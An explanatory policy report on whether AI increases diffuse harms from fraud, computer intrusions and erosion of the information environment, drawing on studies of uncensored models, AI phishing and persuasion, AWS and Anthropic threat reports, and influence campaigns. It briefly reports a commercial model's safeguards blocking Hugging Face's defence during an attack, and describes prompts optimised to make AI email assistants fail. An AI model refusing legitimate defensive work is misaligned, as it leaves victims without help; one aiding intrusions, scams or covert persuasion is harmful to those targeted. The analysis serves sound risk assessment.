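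Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards. They scored 4 or higher on actionability in 22.5% of cases. The institute wrote in its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that the most useful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) with weakened or removed safeguards. But the two uncensored models made up about one in 15 of the configurations in the study, so at these rates they produced only roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use answers.

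Mai and colleagues concluded that text models give fairly little extra help with these crimes unless the criminal makes a serious effort to get around the safeguards. This is good evidence against the claim that any chatbot can turn a novice into a skilled fraudster, but weaker evidence about total losses. The researchers didn't test images, audio or video, which feature in much of the reported AI fraud, and they tried only simple ways around the safeguards. They also relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of measuring it, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

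Experienced scammers already know how to run a scam, so they may need AI to do the work rather than to give advice. Mai and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that capability tests can misjudge the risk when they leave out lower costs and larger scale.

An experiment on *romance-baiting*, in which a scammer spends weeks or months building an online relationship before asking for money, often for a fake investment, comes closer to answering that question. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI model with human operators in seven-day conversations, without telling participants that AI was involved. Participants trusted the AI more, and if there were no real difference in trust, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They also complied with 46% of the AI's requests, against 18% of the human operators'. However, the experiment measured compliance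 with a task, and people may be much more careful with their savings.

Gangs often run these scams from guarded compounds, where trafficked or coerced workers each manage dozens of conversations. If the gangs replaced the workers with AI and approached the same number of people with the same success, AI would be involved in every loss without adding to the total. Fewer people might then suffer forced labour. But if AI made conversations cheap enough for the gangs to approach ten times as many people, losses could rise even if AI were no more persuasive than the workers.

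The evidence on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, is harder to interpret. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group of participants rate 35 emails that AI had written using people's public social media data, and another group rate real phishing emails. The AI emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious. But participants tended to be less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal (a correlation of −0.49), and a patient human could also have tailored emails to their targets, so the result doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of personal detail. The group that read the AI emails also scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing (0.51 against 0.58).

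Suspicion ratings also don't measure successful deception. Mai and colleagues describe an experiment by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen in which AI-generated phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. In other tests, people fell for about 9% to 20% of simulated phishing attacks, according to figures collected in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). The tests used different people and messages, so the comparison doesn't show that AI emails are no better than others. A success rate for AI emails means little unless the same experiment also tests emails written without AI.

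None of these experiments measured how many more scams criminals attempt because of AI, which may be AI's largest contribution to fraud. Losses wouldn't necessarily rise in proportion to attempts. Gallup found that 41% of American adults already face at least one attempted scam a day. If AI doubled the number of attempts but people became wary enough that each was half as likely to succeed, losses would stay the same, though people would have to check twice as many messages.

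### Fraud that AI prevents

Banks and email services can also use AI to block suspicious payments and messages. Loss figures count only the scams that get through, so they can't show how much this saves. Suppose AI adds $2 billion a year to what scammers take, while detection systems that use AI stop $3 billion a year in fraud that older systems would have missed. AI would then reduce losses by $1 billion a year, even if complaints that mention AI were rising.

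There is little good evidence on the size of this offset. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* describes phishing detection by language models as understudied, especially where the model makes the decision itself instead of advising a person. It also found that changing an AI email assistant's instructions could drastically change its performance. When the researchers deliberately optimised valid instructions to cause failure, assistants could get more than 97% of cases wrong. That is a worst case, not a typical failure rate, but it means a good result for one detection system may not hold for another built on the same model.

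Whether to subtract the fraud that AI prevents depends on the decision. A government that wants to know whether AI has made fraud worse overall needs the net figure. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard against scam messages needs to know how much fraud the safeguard would prevent and how much it would hinder honest users. A bank's detection system may save its customers billions of dollars, but it will do so whether or not the developer adds the safeguard.

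## Do many small AI-assisted intrusions add up to a serious cyber risk?

An *intrusion*, or break-in to a computer system, can cost its victim far more than a scam, because the victim may lose days of work and have to rebuild its network. At an average of $150,000 each, as in the invented example of 10,000 companies above, about 6,700 intrusions would cost $1 billion in total, even though no single intrusion would cost close to $1 billion.

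AI has already helped a criminal with modest skills break into hundreds of systems in a few weeks. It is much harder to show how many more break-ins happen because of AI, and published accounts of such campaigns rarely include loss figures.

### Why frameworks look for harder targets

Most frontier safety frameworks focus on more dramatic attacks. Developers work backwards from imagined catastrophes, which include destructive attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

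This has led most developers to set two kinds of threshold. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, also consider whether a model can break into *hardened* targets, systems with up-to-date software and strong login checks.

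Hardened targets are a good test of how much risk a model adds. A model that gets into a well-defended bank clearly adds risk, but one that gets into a system with an obvious password may not add much, because a novice with free tools can often do the same. Critical infrastructure matters too, because an attack on a power grid could hurt a great many people before anyone had time to respond.

But a test against hardened targets doesn't measure how many weak ones a criminal could reach. Schools, clinics, town councils and small firms often have nobody whose main job is security. If a model let one criminal break into 500 of them a month instead of 5, the losses would be 100 times as large, even with ordinary targets and old techniques.

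The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes AI help that lets one attacker do enormous damage from "cumulative" help, which could create enough novice attackers to upset the balance between attack and defence. It lists how to define cumulative help as an open question.

### Campaigns against many victims

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes the best-documented case. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so an intruder who controls it has a way in. The attackers found devices with weak passwords and no second login check, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software.

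The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write software and decide what to do inside a victim's network. AWS rated the attackers' own technical skill as low to medium and judged that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. They could follow a plan but struggled when a network didn't match it. They usually failed against well-defended systems and moved on to easier ones. A developer who tested a model only against well-defended systems might have seen the same failures and concluded that the model gave attackers little help.

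AWS gave no figure for losses. The attackers stole complete sets of login details from several organisations and tried to get into their backups. Criminals often do this before they deploy *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but AWS didn't report that these attackers deployed any. If each of 600 firewalls belonged to a different organisation and each organisation lost $150,000, the campaign would have cost $90 million, and about 11 such campaigns would cost $1 billion. The true cost may well be lower, since some organisations seem to have owned several of the firewalls.

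Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a campaign with fewer victims and larger demands, in which a criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find vulnerable systems, work inside the victims' networks, steal and sort the data, and decide how much money to demand. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

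The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. If 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the ransoms would have totalled $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's $1 billion threshold. That total excludes the cost of repairs and the harm to people whose medical records the criminal stole. Claude Code was working from a file of the criminal's preferred methods, so the criminal probably wasn't a novice, and the case is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill.

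By autumn 2026, an intrusion campaign could take very little labour. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 25 September, a hacker set AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision) to work on more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, the agents got into about 100 companies, including large ones such as the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per break-in. The harm is unknown. Reuters, which first reported the campaign, couldn't determine whether the hacker had stolen any data, according to *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

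The price of a break-in may matter more than the number of victims. If a break-in costs $50, a criminal can profit by stealing a few hundred dollars, so people and organisations with little to steal become worthwhile targets. An attack on the programming platform OpenCode in October 2026 caused losses on that scale. Forlini reports that the intruders got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, and that some users lost as much as $1,700. For those users, the result was much like being scammed.

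### Did intrusions rise in 2026?

Companies tend to publish their most striking cases. Anthropic says the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical ones. They show what criminals can do with AI, but not how often criminals do it.

Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident response firms (which help organisations deal with break-ins). Most of the firms reported sharp increases in October 2026, many of them between 30% and 100%.

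| Firm | Change in incidents, October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | +200% | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than +100% | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | +72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | About +67% each | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | +60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | +41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | +27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

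The rise is probably real, since so many firms saw it, but its size is uncertain. The firms don't all count the same thing, and most sell protection against the attacks they are counting. Requests for help are an especially poor measure when firms are fully booked, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another, and both may log the call. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Counts of completed work can understate the rise, because a fully booked firm can't take on more cases.

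Rapid7's figures are the most directly relevant to small harms. They show lower-level intrusions rising sharply while severe incidents stayed level, so a rule with a high per-incident threshold would have missed the increase. One would expect this pattern if AI mainly helped criminals attack weak targets.

Other firms saw cases become more demanding. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours. At Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant could once handle now need 5 to 20 people, according to *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026). More work doesn't necessarily mean more damage, but these reports make it hard to conclude that only minor intrusions are increasing.

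The number of intrusions can be a poor guide to the money lost. In October, on the same day that Sygnia was turning victims away, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It would take 40,000 break-ins at $150,000 each to cost as much. Reuters mentioned the theft in its account of the AI-related attacks but didn't explain what part AI played.

Insurance claims would be a better measure of the trend than the workload of incident response firms. An insurer knows how many customers it covers, so it can calculate what share of them suffer a break-in each year. It can also calculate what the average break-in costs. But the claims that Henderson and colleagues grouped by cause run only to 2024, too early to show the effect of the AI agents that criminals used in 2026. Claims also leave out uninsured victims, who probably include many of the smallest.

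### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Ransomware was shutting down hospitals and pipelines long before criminals had capable AI agents. Sabin also reports that a threat analyst at GuidePoint Security was already swamped before October because criminal gangs had returned from their usual summer lull. This seasonal return could inflate a comparison with the 2026 average, such as Cisco's, but it can't easily explain a rise from one October to the next unless the lull was unusual in one of the two years.

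AI contributed to the extra work even where no criminal had used it. In October, researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Security teams then had to find out which of their customers were exposed. One team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which didn't work.

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) calls the attack AI-assisted in its headline, but reports that the security company Bitdefender found only signs of "possible" AI use by the attackers, who got into three networks. Governments have been more definite. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister said attackers had used AI against the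 Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government blamed AI attacks for damage to its digital services. As with fraud, though, some of these attacks might have succeeded without AI.

The same problem affects the most striking statistic, in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). Suppose a security firm saw 1,000 ransomware attacks last October and 1,600 this October, and linked 84% of this October's attacks, or 1,344, to AI. If there would again have been 1,000 attacks without AI, AI added 600, fewer than half of the attacks linked to it.

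The AWS case is stronger evidence of what AI adds because the attackers left their plans and software on a server that investigators could read. The investigators could therefore compare what the attackers did with what they seemed able to do without AI. But the claim that the campaign would once have needed a larger team rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. Other criminals could also have found the same weak passwords, so some victims might have been hacked anyway.

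The security company CrowdStrike warned that AI would probably make low-skilled hackers much more dangerous over the next 12 months, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the forecast is consistent with the low cost of the September campaign.

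### What AI does for defenders

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maintainers. The PHP flaws are the most important recent example, and *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) describes one that was a decade old. Every website that installs a fix for such a flaw is then safer from attackers, whether or not they use AI.

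The disruption and new risks come before the benefit. Several European governments took websites offline after the researchers' discovery. Criminals can also use a published fix to locate the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A large bank may install a fix within hours, while a school with one part-time technician may take months. If so, AI could make well-run organisations safer and leave weak ones more exposed, at least for a while.

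Defenders can use AI during an attack too. When an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to get help from a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help fend off the attack. Safeguards that don't distinguish defenders from attackers can therefore leave a victim without help. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but attackers can use them just as freely.

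Some experts argue that organisations can largely control the threat from AI agents with well-established security measures, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. The firewall campaign supports this view, since stronger passwords and a second login check would probably have stopped most of it. But these measures were standard advice long before 2026, and the owners of more than 600 firewalls hadn't followed it. Even if the experts are right, small organisations may not adopt these measures before criminals reach them.

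### One flaw, thousands of victims

Unlike most scams, intrusions can have a common cause, because thousands of organisations use the same software. Many small firms store their customer records with a software company instead of running their own systems. A criminal who breaks into that company can reach the data of every firm it serves.

Anthropic describes two such cases from 2026, both involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one, the intruders broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login credentials covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In the other, an intruder used Claude to speed up a break-in at another provider and took data from thousands of its customers. Whether the second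 case crosses a threshold may depend on how an analyst groups the losses, as with the faulty CrowdStrike update.

Criminals can also share an AI tool. The hacker who attacked 1,200 websites used Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups have misused it. Groups that share a tool still choose their own victims and times, so their attacks are less likely to happen at once than attacks through a single flaw. But any improvement to the tool makes every group more effective. Sharing a tool also gives investigators a reason to look at the groups' attacks together, even if the groups have never been in contact.

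AI products are also becoming software that many businesses share. Anthropic reports that one criminal extracted access keys from an AI company's testing system, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Stolen keys let criminals run further attacks at the victim's expense and in the victim's name. If thousands of businesses relied on one AI assistant with such a weakness, anyone who found it could expose them all.

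A shared flaw threatens an insurer more than one very large claim does. An insurer that charges each of the 10,000 companies in the earlier example $2,000 a year collects $20 million in annual premiums. If the break-ins are independent, claims will exceed premiums less than once in a thousand years. But if one shared flaw exposes every customer, the insurer owes $1.5 billion, or 75 years of premiums.

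Policy limits, the usual protection against a large claim, don't help much when many small claims arrive together. A $50 million limit on a big manufacturer's policy caps what the insurer can lose on that policy. But if 10,000 small customers each have a $150,000 limit, they can all claim in the same week, for a total of $1.5 billion. To cap that total, the insurer would need a limit on the whole event, which means deciding in advance which claims belong to the same event.

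The insurer could instead refuse to cover losses caused by AI. This would only move the losses onto its customers, and the exclusion would be hard to apply. Suppose researchers use AI to find a flaw, and a criminal then exploits it without AI to break into a clinic. The insurer could deny the claim on the grounds that AI caused the loss, and the clinic could dispute that.

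## Is AI wearing down the information people rely on, and can that be measured?

Damage to the *information environment* (the news, web pages, experts and tools that people use to find out what is true) is harder to measure than losses from fraud and intrusions, which could be added up. Researchers can study five parts of it separately: how much text and imagery AI produces, whether people come to believe false things, whether they stop believing true ones, how much extra work AI creates for people who check information, and how much people depend on AI assistants. AI has clearly increased the volume of material and the work of checking it. The evidence on belief and trust is more mixed, and much of it comes from short experiments.

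### AI text and images on the web

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from close to zero before 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bases this estimate on 5.1 million pages from 71 web snapshots that the Common Crawl Foundation had archived since January 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

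Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so the share of pages it flags differs from the share that AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If it flags 21.5% of all pages, the true share p satisfies 0.80p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.215, so p is 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimated the rates of false alarms partly from pages collected before 2022, when AI text was rare.

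Most of the growth was on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected group of sites, 11.6% in the best-connected group, and about 6% of American government and university pages. Someone who clicked links at random would spend about 30% of the time on the best-connected sites, which hold only 4% of the pages. Readers therefore probably see less AI text than the 24% suggests.

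Visokay and colleagues cite Graphite, a marketing firm, which found that AI's share of new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of the whole web can still rise during such a period. If AI wrote a steady 40% of new pages, its share of all pages would rise towards 40% as new pages accumulated. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers.

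*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a finding that AI generated about 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 American presidential election.

None of these counts measured accuracy. A dog-walking service that uses AI to tidy up its home page hasn't misled anyone, and a person can write a false page without AI. The counts show how much more material there is to read and check, but they don't measure the damage it does.

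### Persuasion and false belief

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

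Most of AI's persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. It also found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, so AI articles and posts may be less persuasive than AI conversations.

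AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

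This shows that AI could spread false beliefs, but not that it does so overall. The experiments were mostly about policies, on which people can reasonably disagree, and other experiments have used AI to correct errors. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, using a pooled analysis of 2,594 people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories as well as to reject them. Whether AI strengthens or weakens these beliefs depends largely on its instructions.

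Opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised far more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

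Outside experiments, much AI-made falsehood is too trivial or unconvincing to matter. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated. They judged that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, abuse or a dangerous health decision, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. Of those 66, too few people believed 24, 19 were about inconsequential topics, and 17 were only slightly wrong.

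Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so 46 out of 112 isn't the share of harmful items among all AI falsehoods. Full Fact was certain or almost certain that AI was involved in only 46 of the 112 cases, coincidentally the same number. The researchers assessed potential harm, including what repeated exposure to similar claims might contribute, but didn't measure how much harm people suffered.

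### Distrust of true material

People may react to fakes by doubting things that are real. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to weaken trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate. If so, a study that measured only changes in votes would miss the main effect.

The clearest experiments are about labels. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes one in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate than human-written ones, even when the headlines were true. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which telling people about AI use lowered their trust. It also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI writing when they know they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. People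 who read the web are increasingly in this situation.

People can also suspect work that has no label. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had written that an AI detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Because detectors are imperfect, some honest writers will be accused of using AI, and many won't be able to prove they didn't.

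Less trust isn't always worse, because some of what people see is false. Suppose people believe 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones. Then warnings about deepfakes make them more suspicious, and they believe 60% of true stories and 20% of false ones. If half the stories are false, they still misjudge 30 in every 100. But if only 5% are false, they go from misjudging 21 in every 100 to misjudging 39, and 38 of those 39 are true stories they don't believe. A survey that measured only trust in the news couldn't distinguish these cases.

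Warnings about AI can cause some of the harm they warn about. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch on how alarm about disinformation can make people less satisfied with democracy. They also cite a study from early in the Covid-19 pandemic that linked feeling misinformed to lower compliance with health guidelines. The study predates ChatGPT, so this kind of distrust doesn't require AI, although AI could make it more common.

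The field lacks research that follows the same people for years and records how many fakes they encounter and which true reports they reject. The label experiments show an immediate reaction to material that people believe AI made, but not whether that reaction spreads to other material.

### The burden on people who check things

The evidence of overload is easier to interpret. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, contained 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions to each of the two previous conferences. The organisers wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They limited authors to five submissions each and asked for a video in which an author explains the work.

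If each paper needs three reviews and each review takes five hours, the extra 865 papers would require about 13,000 hours of experts' time. Some of the papers may contain important results, so the time isn't necessarily wasted, but experts have to spend it before anyone knows which papers those are.

Maintainers of open-source software face the same problem. Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, reports that some have stopped accepting AI-generated reports of security flaws because they can't keep up. Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, said that most of these reports probably describe real bugs, but that many may not be worth a maintainer's time. OpenAI runs its own programme for finding flaws, which coordinates with maintainers and supplies tested fixes, so Aiello has an interest in how other reports compare with OpenAI's. Maintainers had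 accepted 458 of that programme's 661 fixes, or 69%.

Overload can begin suddenly. If a maintainer can check 20 reports a week, an increase from 10 to 18 causes no backlog. An increase from 18 to 22 creates a backlog that grows by about 100 reports a year, and an urgent report may wait behind dozens of trivial ones. A maintainer who then refuses all AI-generated reports also loses the useful ones, which leaves everyone who runs the software less safe. This is an erosive harm even though nobody has lied, so a filter for false content wouldn't prevent it.

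### Dependence on assistants

People may check less for themselves if an assistant gives them a quick answer. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers picked one in five products at random to be sponsored and told a chatbot to promote them. Participants chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance, even though the products carried a "Sponsored" label and the researchers had told participants that the chatbot would promote some products.

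Participants valued these products at least as much as other participants valued products chosen without the chatbot's persuasion, so it is hard to say whether the chatbot harmed them. The chatbot may have given them good advice, or it may have persuaded them to like whatever it was selling.

A label may work better when it reveals the chatbot's purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested conversations on 60 British policy questions, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its persuasive effect. The shopping experiment shows that such a reduction can be small.

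Relying on AI can also help people judge the news. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed political headlines to 1,000 people. AI credibility scores influenced their judgements more than likes and shares did, and reduced partisan bias. This is an improvement if the scores are accurate, but when millions of people use the same scores, one error can mislead all of them in the same direction, which would be a common-cause harm.

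Millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states, which researchers believe was built to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. Such a site could affect voters even if it had almost no human readers, and the usual measures of reach, such as views and shares, wouldn't detect that effect.

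### Influence campaigns and their audiences

Most AI-assisted influence campaigns that researchers have caught reached few people. OpenAI rates the campaigns it tracks on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Few have risen above level 1 or 2.

One operation ran a channel called Newstop Africa, with an AI newsreader. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or the media had cited them. A fake Russian think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 did slightly better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* puts it at the low end of level 3, where a campaign appears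 on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences.

Two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, spread further. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated a Russian campaign at level 5 and an Iranian one at level 4, the first it considered high-impact. The Russians ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also circulated a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

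The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one of these publications had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign's own AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. The articles had a larger potential audience because editors accepted them, so the campaign succeeded by relying on the publications' credibility rather than by posting more.

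A high rating still doesn't show that many people changed their minds. An official denial is evidence that a claim worried the government, and the denial may have introduced the claim to new people. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. OpenAI wrote that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Employees of the Russian centre wrote much of its research themselves. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it finds, and the best-hidden ones may be different.

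### The case for scepticism

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Before the 2024 elections, prominent commentators warned of a flood of deepfakes. Simon and Altay reviewed those elections and concluded that AI did not have the large effects predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) agrees that campaigns used AI to fake events less than researchers had expected, but argues that the focus on deepfakes draws attention away from other uses, such as rewording one message many times so that it seems to come from many people.

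Sceptics have a good explanation for the small effects. They argue that demand limits the spread of falsehood, so making false material easier to produce won't have much effect. People have only so much attention, and there was already more false material online than anyone could read. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen can find a hundred articles saying so, so one more written by AI adds little, and someone who doesn't want to believe it will ignore them all. If the sceptics are right, one would expect results like the 24 items in the Full Fact sample that too few people believed, and the four retweets.

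Even Hackenburg and colleagues, who found the largest persuasive effects, share some of these doubts. They note that the amount of content people see varies far more than how persuasive each piece is. Their participants also spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, and most people wouldn't give a political campaign that much time without being paid.

The argument from demand is strong for articles, posts and videos but weaker for assistants. People come to an assistant wanting an answer, so a propagandist who influences that answer doesn't have to compete for attention. The argument also doesn't cover overload, since a reviewer has to read a bad paper whether or not anyone wants it. The evidence from 2024 predates the models and agents of 2026, so it can't show that the same limits will hold.

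### Small effects on a billion people

Li and colleagues reply that even modest effects can matter if they last, reinforce one another or reach large populations. If an assistant with a billion users leads one in 1,000 of them to believe something harmful, it has misled a million people.

An ordinary experiment couldn't detect an effect of that size. Suppose 5% of people hold the harmful belief without the assistant and 5.1% hold it with the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than 750,000 people in each group, over 100 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues had in total. If a study finds no effect, the assistant could therefore still have harmed a million users or helped a million. Only companies with a very large user base could easily run an experiment big enough to tell.

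Effects on opinion can also cancel out, unlike money lost to scams. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, a million of them discuss an election with a persuasive AI, and 2% of those switch from one candidate to the other. If all 20,000 switch in the same direction, the margin moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive AI, the margin may not move. A slight lean in one widely used assistant is a greater worry, because its effects all push in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

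Repeated conversations with an AI might make up for the fading of each one's effect. Suppose a person has a conversation every month that moves their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any change remains a month later. If the effects simply add, the total change will eventually reach about 17 points after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. A study that followed up a month after a single conversation would find a change of only 4 points. But the tenth conversation may have much less effect than the first, and the experiments described above don't test years of repeated use.

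### Why there is no unit of damage

No single threshold can cover all five parts, because they have no quantity in common. An increase in what researchers count also doesn't always mean that things have got worse.

| Part | What researchers count | Why more may not be worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI text and images | Share of pages or pictures | The material may be accurate and useful |
| Changed beliefs | Points on an agreement scale | The new belief may be true |
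| Lost trust | Lower ratings of accuracy | The material may deserve less trust |
| Checking work | Submissions, reports, hours | The extra material may be valuable |
| Dependence | Share of choices that follow the AI | The advice may be good |

There is also no agreed way to weigh these quantities against each other, for example to decide how many points of lost trust in a newspaper are as bad as 1,000 hours of reviewing. An analyst could pick weights and produce an index, but the total would depend mostly on the weights.

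Only the time spent checking is easy to convert into money. At $100 an hour, the 13,000 hours of extra reviewing would cost $1.3 million, so it would take about 770 such conferences to reach California's $1 billion threshold. This cost leaves out the more serious harm, that tired reviewers may approve wrong results and other researchers may build on them.

Counting deaths and financial losses can capture some of the later consequences. If a false rumour contributes to a riot, a regulator can count the injuries and burned buildings. But that count doesn't measure the years of growing distrust that may have made people readier to believe the rumour. Investigators would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of politicians, newspapers and the event that started the rumour.

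A harm can matter even if there is no unit for measuring it. European law already requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to civic debate without converting them into deaths or money. However, if a rule applies only above a numerical threshold, harms that haven't been quantified will count as zero.

### When every answer is acceptable

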